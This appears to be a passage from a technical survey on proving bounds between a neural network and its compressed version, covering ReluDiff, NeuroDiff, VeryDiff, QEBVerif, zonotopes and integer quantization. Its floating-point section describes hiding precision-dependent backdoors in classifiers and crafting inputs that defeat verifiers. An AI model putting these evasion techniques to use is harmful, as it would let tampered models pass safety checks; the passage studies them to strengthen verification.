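| Separate intervals | [−25.76, 22.93] |
| Merged network in ReluVal | [−21.36, 19.13] |
| Differences at every layer | [−0.53, 6.81] |

Merging the networks narrows the range by only a sixth, because ReluVal has to replace formulas with constants at the unstable neurons before it subtracts. The differential range is less than a fifth as wide as the merged one.

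### Choosing which input to split

If the bound is still larger than epsilon, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it cuts the input region in two and analyzes each half separately. One cut at $x = 0$ is enough for the example pair. On the left half, the first neuron is off and the second is on in both networks, so the difference is exactly $-0.1x$. On the right half, the first neurons differ by exactly $0.1x$ and the second ones by between 0 and 0.1, so $f - g$ lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The bound is now 0.1, the true value. The merged zonotope still gave 0.322 after the same cut.

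When there are several inputs, the tool must choose which input's interval to split. ReluVal picks the input with the most influence on the output, but that input may affect both networks almost equally. ReluDiff therefore estimates each input's influence on the difference between the outputs. It works backwards through each network to bound the slope of the output with respect to each input, treating the slope of an unstable ReLU as anything from 0 to 1. It then subtracts one network's slope from the other's and multiplies a bound on the result by the width of the input's interval.

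In an example by Paulsen and colleagues, the input $x_1$ has an interval of width 1.5 and a slope of 1.1 in $f$. The input $x_2$ has an interval of width 1 and a slope between −0.5 and 0. ReluVal would split the interval of $x_1$, because its width times its slope is 1.65, compared with at most 0.5 in magnitude for $x_2$. But the slopes of the two networks differ by only 0.1 for $x_1$ and by as much as 1 for $x_2$, so ReluDiff splits the interval of $x_2$.

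ReluDiff's slope calculation is also loose, because it bounds the slopes of $f$ and $g$ separately before subtracting them. For the example pair, both slopes lie in [0, 3], so the computed slope difference is [−3, 3], while the true difference lies between −0.1 and 1. The loose range can lead to a poor choice of cut, but it can't make the final bound wrong.

### What ReluDiff proved

Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three MNIST classifiers of handwritten digits, and one network that recognizes human activities from smartphone sensors. To obtain $g$, they shortened each weight from 32 to 16 bits, which typically changes it by less than 0.1%. With 30 minutes per problem, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties. ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly 322, both run on merged networks.

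On one group of 42 ACAS Xu problems, ReluDiff finished in under a minute, while ReluVal needed more than six hours and left eight unsolved. ReluDiff examined about 66,000 subregions and ReluVal more than 66 million. Each further level of splitting can double the number of subregions, so even moderately tighter bounds can greatly reduce the work.

The largest digit classifier has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Paulsen and colleagues took 100 images and let every pixel change by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels. ReluDiff proved only 22 of the 100 resulting properties, and the other tools proved none. ReluDiff's bounds after a single pass were still nearly 100 times tighter than ReluVal's and about ten times tighter than DeepPoly's, but splitting the input region could do little to tighten them further because the network has 784 inputs.

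These proofs cover only the score of one chosen class, so they don't bound the largest difference over all outputs. The tolerance, epsilon, also varied. It was 0.05 for ACAS Xu, whose scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 for the digit classifiers, whose scores typically range from −10 to 10.

### Sloping bounds and variables for hidden neurons

When both neurons of a pair are unstable, ReluDiff keeps only two constants, so the difference no longer depends on $x$. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, replaced the constants with sloping bounds. Since $r$ lies between 0 and $d$, the upper bound must stay above both 0 and $d$, and the lower bound must stay below both. If $d$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, suitable bounds are

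$$\frac{-l}{u - l}\,(d - u) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(d - l).$$

For each pair of neurons in the example, this gives $0.05x - 0.05 \le r \le 0.05x + 0.05$. When the output layer subtracts one pair's difference from the other's, the terms in $x$ cancel, leaving [−0.1, 0.1]. The bound on the discrepancy is therefore exactly 0.1 without any cut. Paulsen and Wang also derive tighter bounds for cases in which one of the two neurons is always on.

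The tool NeuroDiff also gives some hidden neurons their own variable to represent the difference at that neuron. If this difference reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, the variable partly cancels. On a small network with two inputs between −2 and 2, ReluDiff's range for the output difference was [−3.11, 2.56]. Sloping bounds narrowed it to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding a variable for one hidden neuron narrowed it further to [−1.65, 1.18].

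Adding variables doesn't always help, because each one enlarges the matrices the program has to multiply. NeuroDiff also doesn't define new variables in terms of earlier ones, so it replaces the earlier ones with their bounds, and they can no longer cancel. It therefore caps the number of variables and assigns them to the earliest unstable neurons, whose errors have the most layers to grow through.

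The two additions work much better together than alone. On the largest digit classifier, with every pixel free to change by 8 grey levels, Paulsen and Wang measured the average bound after one pass:

| Version | Average bound |
|---|---|
| ReluDiff with better bounds on single neurons | 3.80 |
| With variables only | 3.77 |
| With sloping bounds only | 2.39 |
| With both | 1.30 |

This is probably because ReluDiff's constant bounds remove a variable at the next unstable pair of neurons, while sloping bounds keep it further into the network.

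NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels on this classifier, while the improved ReluDiff's performance began to decline at 4. On ACAS Xu, Paulsen and Wang reduced the tolerance, epsilon, from 0.05 to 0.01, which is more useful because the scores span only 1. Their table shows 138 proofs for NeuroDiff and 91 for the improved ReluDiff, a gap of 47, though the text gives it as 53. At the old tolerance, the improved ReluDiff left only two problems unproved, compared with 19 for the original version. Better bounds on the individual neurons and a newer computer may account for much of that progress.

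### Differential zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues extended the idea to zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. It passes zonotopes for $f$, $g$ and their difference through the network together, one layer at a time. All three use the same noise symbols for the input. The difference zonotope can also use the symbols that the other two gain at unstable neurons, and it has some of its own. It starts at zero, and the affine rule above updates it at each layer using the activations from $g$'s zonotope.

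At a ReLU, VeryDiff distinguishes the same nine cases, six of which need no new symbol for the difference. For example, if the neuron in $f$ is unstable and the one in $g$ is always off, the difference is the output of $f$, which $f$'s own zonotope already encloses. If one neuron is unstable and the other is always on, VeryDiff corrects $d$ for the inputs at which the unstable neuron is off and adds a symbol for the error in this correction.

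For two unstable neurons with $d$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the rule is

$$r = \lambda\,(d - l) - \mu + \mu\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\max(-l,\, u)}{2} .$$

The upper edge of this strip, where $\epsilon_{\text{new}} = 1$, is NeuroDiff's upper bound. The lower edge of a zonotope must be parallel to the upper edge, so VeryDiff moves the same line down until it lies below both 0 and $d$. NeuroDiff's lower bound can have a different slope, which makes it tighter unless $l = -u$.

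Here, the height of the error strip around a neuron is at most the largest absolute value of $d$, however widely the two inputs vary. With an ordinary zonotope on the merged network, the strip grows with the range of the neuron's input.

For the example pair, $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.1$ for both pairs of neurons, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.05$. With $\epsilon_1 = x$ as before, and $\epsilon_6$ and $\epsilon_7$ as the new symbols, the differences after the ReLU are

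$$r_1 = 0.05\epsilon_1 + 0.05\epsilon_6, \qquad r_2 = 0.05\epsilon_1 + 0.05\epsilon_7 .$$

Subtracting them gives $f - g = 0.05\epsilon_6 - 0.05\epsilon_7$, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. All the methods so far can now be compared on this pair:

| Method | Bound on the discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Separate exact ranges | 3.6 |
| Difference intervals, published rule | 2.1 |
| Merged, zonotope | 1.411 |
| Difference intervals, tightened rule | 0.2 |
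| Difference intervals, tightened rule, cut at 0 | 0.1 |
| NeuroDiff's sloping bounds | 0.1 |
| Differential zonotope | 0.1 |
| True value | 0.1 |

The exact match is partly luck. The range [−0.1, 0.1] is still twice as wide as the true range, [0, 0.1], and the terms in $\epsilon_1$ cancel only because both pairs of inputs differ by the same $0.1x$. If $g$'s second weight were −0.8 instead of −1, the differential zonotope would give a bound of 0.2, while the true discrepancy would be about 0.111.

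VeryDiff also cuts the input region when its bound is too loose. To choose which input to cut, it records how strongly each one affects the unstable neuron behind every noise symbol. An input with little direct effect on the output can therefore rank highly if cutting it would make the ReLU steps more accurate. Teuber and colleagues don't claim that this procedure eventually settles every problem.

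### How VeryDiff compares with other tools

Teuber and colleagues tested epsilon-equivalence on networks with pruned neurons, a larger change than shortening weights to 16 bits. For ACAS Xu, 5% to 30% of the neurons were removed, and epsilon was 0.05. For an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 5% were removed, and epsilon was 1. The benchmarks came from VeriPrune, an earlier tool for pruned networks. Teuber and colleagues found its available code equivalent to ReluDiff's.

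There were 306 ACAS Xu problems and 701 MNIST problems, each with a limit of two minutes:

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proofs | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

Marabou is a general verifier, and NNEquiv compares networks using star sets. VeryDiff proved the most properties on both benchmarks, but it found fewer MNIST counterexamples than $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN or NNEquiv. Teuber and colleagues suspect that $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN found more because of its adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that break a property. Such a search doesn't depend on how VeryDiff computes its bounds, so one could run it before VeryDiff.

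Teuber and colleagues measured how much the difference zonotope contributes by switching it off. Without it, VeryDiff subtracts the zonotope of $g$ from that of $f$, with shared input symbols, as in the merged analysis. This version proved 149 ACAS Xu properties instead of 150 and was usually slightly faster on the problems that both versions solved. On MNIST, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23. VeryDiff therefore needs differential verification for its lead on MNIST, but hardly at all for its lead on ACAS Xu.

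The number of inputs probably explains the contrast, since splitting the input region can make up for loose bounds with five inputs but hardly with 784. In the MNIST tests, tracking differences helped most clearly on large input regions, where the version without it failed entirely.

NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, so it required a separate comparison. On this easier single-output property, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu problems and 457 MNIST problems, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

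Rounding errors are a gap in all these proofs. ReluDiff rounds its own calculations outward to keep its bounds safe, but this doesn't account for the rounding errors $f$ and $g$ make when they run. Teuber and colleagues point out that none of the available equivalence tools has a principled argument for soundness in floating-point arithmetic, and for this reason they left out the 16-bit networks. (QEBVerif, a separate tool, is specific to quantized networks.)

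### Matching neurons and small changes

Differential verification requires $f$ and $g$ to have the same number of layers and every neuron of $f$ to have a partner in $g$. Quantization keeps the architecture, so each neuron already has one. If pruning deletes individual weights, one can set them to zero. If it removes whole neurons, Li and colleagues put a neuron that always outputs zero in each vacant place, so that the remaining neurons are still compared with the right partners.

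If a neuron of $f$ is always on and its partner is a dummy that outputs zero, their difference is the neuron's entire activation, which may be large. The method is still sound in this case, but it has no advantage over analyzing the neuron on its own.

Matching neurons poorly can make the method worse than an ordinary analysis. Suppose we swap the two hidden neurons of $g$, along with their output weights. The function $g$ stays the same, but the method now compares $2.1x$ with $0.5 - x$, and $0.5 - 0.9x$ with $2x$. The differential zonotope's bound rises from 0.1 to 5.75, which is more than the 3.6 we get from the separate ranges. One safeguard is to compute the merged bound as well and keep the smaller of the two, since both are sound.

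A student network's neurons usually have no sensible match in the original network, even if identity layers and dummy neurons give the two networks the same shape. The merged network is the better choice for such pairs.

*MUC-G4* (2025) gives indirect evidence about which kinds of compression preserve a matching between neurons. Its method verifies a compressed network by reusing parts of the original network's proof, namely combinations of neuron states that are contradictory. Many of these combinations remained contradictory after quantization, which suggests that most neurons kept their on-off behaviour. Pruning could make the neurons less similar, and the verifier then had to search more.

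The advantage of differential verification shrinks as the weight changes grow. If we move the weights of $g$ halfway towards those of $f$, to 2.05 and −0.95, the true discrepancy halves to 0.05, and so does the differential bound, while the merged zonotope's bound falls only from 1.41 to 1.39.

Teuber and colleagues measured this on small networks that classify grains of rice, although the property they checked concerned predicted classes. They added up the absolute weight changes across each network. When the total was below 20, tracking differences made the proofs more than 100 times faster in the median case, and the speedup shrank as the total grew. The speedup was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Deeper networks accumulate more weight changes, and each layer adds approximation errors.

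The method can still work on networks retrained after pruning, even though retraining can change every remaining weight. Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on 3,200 problems using MNIST networks that they had pruned by 21% or 51% and then retrained. It proved 484 properties with the difference zonotope and 106 without it. It found counterexamples for only 310 problems, so about three quarters remained unresolved.

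### The case for ordinary verifiers on merged networks

Some researchers dispute that comparing networks requires a special method. Habeeb and Prabhakar (2024) build a merged network and pass it to $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. Teuber and colleagues cite their work as challenging the view that merged networks are too inefficient to verify.

Merging the two networks is worth trying because it doesn't require matching neurons and it benefits from every improvement in general verifiers, which have far more developers than equivalence tools. A verifier that splits on neurons can also remove much of the looseness of a single pass. In the example pair, cutting at 0 and 0.5 lowered the merged zonotope's bound from 1.411 to 0.144.

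Teuber and colleagues reply with test results. They didn't run Habeeb and Prabhakar's code, but ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on merged networks and treated it as equivalent. VeryDiff proved 24% more ACAS Xu properties than $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN did, and twice as many MNIST properties. Teuber and colleagues say these experiments "conclusively" show the advantage of specialized tools for networks with similar weights.

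That conclusion is too strong, because the setup put $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN at a disadvantage. Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single CPU thread for at most two minutes, so $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN couldn't use a GPU. In the MNIST configuration, it also spent 80% of its time refining the bounds on individual neurons, so they warn that the speedup they measured, more than 500-fold, may be exaggerated. They consider the difference in the number of proofs reliable. A GPU might narrow that difference, but they didn't test this.

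VeryDiff's results without the difference zonotope are better evidence, because the rest of the program and the hardware stayed the same. They support Habeeb and Prabhakar on ACAS Xu, where a merged analysis with enough splitting proved almost as much, but Teuber and colleagues on the MNIST networks, where the merged analysis proved only 23 properties. An engineer could reasonably start with a general verifier for a small controller, but differential bounds are the better first choice for a network with hundreds of inputs and slightly changed weights.

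The two approaches could also be combined. Teuber and colleagues suggest building differential bounds into general verifiers such as Marabou, which would give their existing search methods tight bounds on the difference. For example, a verifier could still split on neurons and run adversarial attacks, but use the difference zonotope to decide when a subproblem is finished.

### Extensions from 2026

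In a 2026 paper, Li and colleagues use differential analysis for their weaker guarantee, which covers only a given share of the region. They start from linear bounds on the output difference, as NeuroDiff does, and then calculate the probability that the difference stays within the tolerance when the inputs follow a known distribution.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* builds on VeryDiff's code but compares one network with itself on two slightly different inputs. The difference zonotope no longer starts at zero because the inputs differ, and the weight-change term disappears because both runs use the same weights. The aim is to prove that small input changes never turn one confident classification into another, anywhere in the input region. Earlier verifiers for this kind of property could handle about 15 ReLU neurons. The new tool, TwoSafe, handled a network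 with 500 neurons in one layer and others with six layers of 50, the same size as the ACAS Xu networks. Its developers also checked the core of their soundness proof with Isabelle, a proof checker.

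## Networks that run in low-precision arithmetic

If quantization rounds only the weights and biases, $g$ is still a ReLU network and every method described so far applies to it. Its activations (the values that neurons pass on) can be any real numbers, as in the example pair. Many chips instead compute entirely in integers, which takes much less energy. They round the result of every hidden neuron and cap it at the largest value they can store. Zhang, Song and Sun give the example of Tesla's self-driving chip, which stores all data and weights as 8-bit integers. A network that runs this way computes a step function, so a bound that accounts only for rounded weights doesn't cover it.

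### The quantization formula

To quantize a number $x$, one divides it by a step size $s$, rounds to the nearest integer and limits the result to the integers that the format can hold:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}(x/s),\; C_{\min},\; C_{\max}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s \cdot x_{\text{int}} .$$

The clamp function replaces values below $C_{\min}$ with $C_{\min}$ and values above $C_{\max}$ with $C_{\max}$. The step is usually a power of two, $s = 2^{-F}$, where $F$ is the number of fractional bits. With $Q$ bits in total, a signed format holds the integers from $-2^{Q-1}$ to $2^{Q-1} - 1$, and an unsigned format holds those from 0 to $2^Q - 1$.

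Rounding the weights of $f$ to two fractional bits gives the weights of $g$. The step is 0.25, so 2.1 is stored as round(8.4) = 8, which represents 2, and −0.9 is stored as round(−3.6) = −4, which represents −1. The bias of 0.5 and the output weights are already multiples of 0.25, so rounding leaves them unchanged.

In *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, Cooke, Mo and Xiang treat this first case. They build the merged network from $f$ and a copy with quantized weights and biases, but their equations leave the activations unrounded, so the guarantee doesn't cover the quantized network running on an integer chip. Their test network has one input, three hidden layers of 50 neurons and random weights, which they truncate to four decimal places. For inputs from 0 to 1, the guaranteed error is 0.5008. They call this very small compared with the range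 of the outputs, but they don't state that range.

### What integer execution adds

An integer layer multiplies integer weights by integer inputs, adds the bias and rescales the sum to the step size of the hidden activations. It then rounds and clamps:

$$\hat{x}^{(i)} = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}(\hat{a}^{(i)}),\; 0,\; C\right),$$

where $\hat{a}^{(i)}$ is the rescaled sum and $C$ is the largest activation the format can hold. The lower limit of zero does the work of the ReLU. The output layer usually neither rounds nor clamps.

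Suppose the first neuron of the example pair receives $x = 0.7$, with inputs in steps of 1/256 and activations in steps of 0.25. The input becomes round(179.2) = 179, and the integer weight is 8. Their product is 1,432, which equals 5.59 activation steps. The neuron rounds this to 6 steps and outputs 1.5. The original neuron outputs 1.47, and with a rounded weight but real-valued activations it would output 1.4.

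The rounding errors partly cancel at this input, but not at every input. With four-bit activations, the largest storable value is 3.75, which nothing in $g$ reaches. The discrepancy over all inputs that are multiples of 1/256 is then about 0.21, at $x = -0.875$. With three bits, the largest storable value is 1.75. At $x = 1$ the first neuron should output 2, so the clamp cuts off 0.25 and the discrepancy rises to 0.35. Both cases use the same weights, which give a discrepancy of only 0.1 when the activations are real-valued.

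*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) shows the same effect on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Over nine neighbouring inputs, the largest error is 0.067 when the whole network runs in 4-bit integers and 0.044 when only the weights are rounded.

### Propagating the difference, then calling a solver

Zhang and colleagues adapt differential verification to integer arithmetic. Their tool, QEBVerif, bounds the difference between matching neurons at every layer and handles weight changes with the rule from the previous section. At each hidden neuron it also widens the interval by half an activation step on each side, the most that rounding can move a value.

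The activation step has 18 combinations of neuron states, compared with nine for two ReLUs. A neuron of $f$ still has three possible states, but the clamp gives a neuron of $g$ six, depending on whether its input can fall below zero, between zero and the upper limit, or above that limit.

For the example pair with 4-bit activations, the ReLU inputs differ by at most 0.1 because of the weights and at most another 0.125 because of rounding. Each pair of neurons therefore differs by at most 0.225, and the bound on the discrepancy is 0.45, about twice the true value. The method is similarly loose on the small network of Zhang and colleagues. For 49 neighbouring inputs, it gives a range of [−0.245, 0.118] for $g - f$. The true range is [−0.152, 0.002], found by running both networks on all 49 inputs.

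These half-steps accumulate from layer to layer. QEBVerif therefore has a symbolic mode, which stores linear bounds on the neurons of both networks in terms of the input and subtracts one formula from the other. Its bounds are usually tighter but take longer to compute. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 8-bit weights, its error intervals were 6.2 wide on average, compared with 226 when the two networks were analyzed separately. Even so, the symbolic mode proved only 27 of 150 properties for that classifier.

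When the rounding steps are very coarse, the symbolic mode can give wider intervals than analyzing the two networks separately. With 4-bit weights and activations on an ACAS Xu network, its average interval at the smallest radius was 145.7 wide, compared with 0.70 for the separate analyses. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to large rounding terms that grow at every layer. Plain interval analysis of $g$ avoids this problem because it can apply the clamp's limits at every neuron.

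If the bound is too loose to prove the property, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program and uses a solver to search for an input on which they differ by at least epsilon. The encoding represents the integer inputs and rounding steps with integer variables, so it is exact apart from the solver's numerical errors. The tool also gives the solver the difference bounds it has computed for the hidden neurons.

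Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 problems, with a limit of one hour each. The symbolic mode alone proved 60.2% of them. Adding the solver raised the share of problems settled, by proof or counterexample, to 85.7%. Giving the solver the difference bounds settled 79 more problems, for a total of 88.6%, though the extra constraints didn't help on some problems. These results cover only the score of the predicted class and only inputs on the integer grid.

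### One noise symbol for rounding and clamping

Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes instead. Their method keeps the usual strip around each ReLU of $f$ and adds a step for the neurons of $g$, whose values have to be rounded and clamped.

Debbas and colleagues draw a single strip around the whole staircase that the rounding and the clamp form together, which adds one noise symbol. Enclosing the rounding first and the clamp second would add two symbols, the first worth half an activation step, and would give a wider enclosure. It would keep the rounding error even for inputs where the neuron is off and the clamp removes that error. Enclosing the rounding first would also widen the range over which the clamp has to be enclosed.

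The input to the first neuron of $g$ ranges from −8 to 8 activation steps. With 4-bit activations, the joint strip extends 2.19 steps to either side of its middle line, compared with a total of 2.38 for two separate strips. The relative gain is larger when the input spans only a few steps. For a range from −1 to 1, the joint strip extends 0.5 steps to either side, compared with 0.625 for two separate strips.

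The strip depends on where the input range $[l, u]$ lies relative to the two ends of the staircase, again measured in activation steps:

| Case | Input range | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entirely below the first step | The constant 0, exact |
| 2 | Entirely above the last step | The constant C, exact |
| 3 | Within the staircase | Slope 1 with an error of half a step, or a constant if the range crosses no jump |
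| 4 | Past both ends | The flatter of two candidate slopes |
| 5 | Past the lower end only | A strip like that of an unstable ReLU, adjusted for rounding |
| 6 | Past the upper end only | The mirror image of case 5 |

With 4-bit activations, the first neuron of $g$ falls under case 5. With 3-bit activations it also passes the upper end, so case 4 applies. Debbas and colleagues prove that each strip is sound and that no other strip with parallel edges is narrower.

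A constrained version adds two inequalities per neuron to exclude outputs outside the staircase's range. Finding the final bounds then takes two linear programs per output. A fuller version uses up to four inequalities to describe the smallest convex shape around each staircase. It tightened the bounds by less than 0.6%, while the two-inequality version was 35% to 46% faster.

For the example pair, rounding and clamping add little to the zonotope bound, because the ReLU strips already account for most of it:

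| How g runs | True discrepancy | Difference intervals | Zonotopes with a shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued activations | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.41 |
| Integers, 4-bit activations | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.61 |
| Integers, 3-bit activations | 0.35 | 0.575 | 1.54 |

### The ACAS Xu experiments

Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks. They used 6, 8 and 10 bits and five sizes of input box, all centred on the same input, for a total of 150 runs. The radius is measured in steps of 1/256, so a box of radius 3 covers about 2% of each input's range and one of radius 26 covers about 20%.

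The results are average widths of the error interval over all five outputs:

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain zonotope took about 2 milliseconds per run, the constrained one 0.38 seconds and QEBVerif 0.56 seconds. Debbas and colleagues conclude that constrained zonotopes are better for small boxes and QEBVerif for large ones.

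Most of this ranking is irrelevant at the scale of the outputs. ACAS Xu scores range from about −0.5 to 0.5. If both networks' scores stay in that range, we know without any analysis that their difference lies between −1 and 1, an interval of width 2. Only the constrained zonotope at radius 3 gives a narrower interval, and its average width of 1.4 still allows an error of at least 0.7 on scores that span 1. From radius 6 upwards, none of the averages is informative, so the difference between a bound of 435 and one of 706 hardly matters.

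Finer quantization gave results only slightly better than the averages. At radius 6 with 10 bits, the widths were still 3.7 for constrained zonotopes and 2.8 for QEBVerif.

The original QEBVerif experiments were more encouraging. On one ACAS Xu network and five inputs, Zhang and colleagues measured average widths of 0.01 at radius 3 with either 8 or 10 bits. At radius 6, the widths were 0.16 with 8 bits and 0.06 with 10, still small enough to be useful. At radius 13, they were 5.8 and 4.5, so the method stops being informative somewhere between radius 6 and radius 13.

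Surprisingly, the same tool at radius 6 with 8 bits gives 0.16 in one paper and 7.6 in the other. Zhang and colleagues counted only the predicted score and used a single network, which may explain the difference. A bound from one ACAS Xu network may not hold for another.

### Why sharing the input hardly mattered

Debbas and colleagues gave the two networks separate input symbols, which looks like the mistake the merged network is meant to avoid. They also tried sharing the symbols, but the average width barely changed, from 361.11 to 361.18. In the example pair, by contrast, sharing lowered the zonotope bound from 4.91 to 1.41.

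The main difference is probably depth. Sharing lets the analysis subtract only the terms for the network's five inputs, while up to 300 noise symbols from each network's hidden neurons stay separate. In the example pair, the input symbol makes up more than 70% of each network's range, but after six layers of unstable neurons, very little of the range may still depend directly on the inputs. Integer execution isn't the reason, because sharing still lowers the example pair's bound from 5.11 to 1.61 with 4-bit activations.

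The clamp also prevents cancellation on large boxes. It limits the activations of $g$ to about 4, while the bounds on the neurons of $f$ keep growing, so the input terms of $f$ have nothing of similar size to cancel against. The experiments support this explanation. At radius 19, the zonotope widths varied by less than 0.3% between 6, 8 and 10 bits, so the bound there mostly measures how loosely the analysis encloses $f$.

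The average width barely reflects the results on small boxes. The two largest radii contribute about 90% of the average of 361, and radius 3 contributes about 0.1%. Even if sharing had halved the width at radius 3, the average would have fallen by only 0.2.

Sharing symbols made the bounds slightly looser at small radii. To share them, Debbas and colleagues must express the rounded input in terms of the exact one, which adds an error of half a step per input. This error enlarges the box by a sixth at radius 3 but by only 2% at radius 26. With separate symbols, they can round the corners of the box directly, which avoids this error.

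So the result shows only that sharing the inputs alone is too little for a deep network, which is also the reason to track differences at every layer. Debbas and colleagues propagate $f$ and $g$ separately and subtract only at the end.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Almost all proofs in this field assume that networks compute with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after nearly every operation. Rounding occurs in both the verifier's calculations and the network's.

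Outward rounding, as in PyRAT and ReluDiff, accounts for the verifier's rounding errors, but the deployed network may also round its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1 when computed from left to right, because $2^{24} + 1$ has too many digits to store. A verifier that works in 64-bit arithmetic with outward rounding returns the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers but excludes the network's result of 0.

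The order of operations also affects the output, and it can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs processed at once. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that outward rounding covers the deployed output if the verifier uses the same precision as the deployed network and adds the numbers in the same order. If the precision or the order is unknown, outward rounding does not guarantee this.

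Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, who wrote that paper, turned this into an attack. They hid sums like the one above in a digit classifier, so that a non-zero result, or in other versions a zero result, would switch on a backdoor. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had an accuracy of 0.11% on a graphics processor when it classified images one at a time, and 98.11% when it classified them in batches of ten. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of their backdoors. They built these networks to deceive, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur.

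Verified properties can also fail on networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained image classifiers to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programs. Their attack depends on starting from an image that the verifier can barely certify, so they adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes wouldn't alter its class. They then searched near the worst permitted change for an image that the real software would misclassify, and found such images for several implementations in PyTorch.

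Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that had a formally verified implementation and calculated without rounding. It still issued false certificates for all three 32-bit image classifiers in the study, but only for input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. A search of the test images found no false certificates at the sizes people normally certify.

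Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those it approved. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false. The search could have missed other counterexamples.

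The same trick can also violate the bound for the example pair. Suppose $f$ has an extra layer that adds a million to the first neuron's output, and the output layer subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the function, so the discrepancy is still exactly 0.1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. At $x = 1$, the computer rounds 1,000,002.1 to 1,000,002.125, so $f$ outputs 2.125 while $g$ outputs 2. The difference is 0.125, which is larger than the proven maximum of 0.1.

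One can repair such a bound by adding the rounding errors of both networks. If $f_{\text{fl}}$ and $g_{\text{fl}}$ are the versions that run in floating point, then

$$\lVert f_{\text{fl}}(x) - g_{\text{fl}}(x) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f_{\text{fl}}(x) - f(x) \rVert + \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert + \lVert g(x) - g_{\text{fl}}(x) \rVert .$$

The methods in the earlier sections bound the middle term. Murray shows how to bound terms like the other two layer by layer, for every input in a region, and the computation takes milliseconds per test image. The method was designed to certify the classifications of one network at a time, but its error bounds could be used here for $f$ and $g$ separately.

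For ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, these terms should be tiny compared with a tolerance of 0.05 or even 0.01. They matter more when compression also lowers the precision of the arithmetic. When Murray ran the unaltered classifiers in 16-bit floating point, the false certificates appeared for changes of up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic.

Integer execution avoids the problem for $g$. Integer sums are exact and don't depend on the order of addition, as long as no intermediate result is too large to store, and the analysis already includes the rounding of each activation. But $f$ usually runs in floating point, and so does the verifier. QEBVerif uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and a commercial solver with its own numerical errors, so its proofs, though exact in theory, are not entirely exact in practice.

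## Using the bound to verify and to build compressed networks

If epsilon is a proven bound on the output discrepancy, $f(x)$ lies within epsilon of $g(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$, so analyzing the small network $g$ also gives information about the large network $f$. In the example pair, the outputs of $g$ range over [−1.5, 2] and the discrepancy is 0.1, so every output of $f$ lies in [−1.6, 2.1]. Bounds can also guide the construction of $g$ by showing which neurons an engineer can remove or merge.

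### Transferring a safety proof from g to f

A safety requirement usually names a set $U$ of unsafe outputs that the network must never produce. To check $f$ by analyzing only $g$, one enlarges this set by epsilon in every direction:

$$U_\epsilon = \{y : \lVert y - u \rVert \le \epsilon \text{ for some } u \in U\}.$$

If $g$ produces no output in $U_\epsilon$ on $X$, then $f$ produces no output in $U$ on $X$. To prove this, suppose that $f(x)$ were in $U$ for some $x$ in $X$. Since $g(x)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$, $g(x)$ would be in $U_\epsilon$, which contradicts the assumption about $g$.

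Here is the check for three requirements on the example network $f$, with an epsilon of 0.1:

| Requirement on f | Outputs g must avoid | Result of the check | Is f safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below 2.2 | 2.1 and above | Passes, since g reaches only 2 | Yes |
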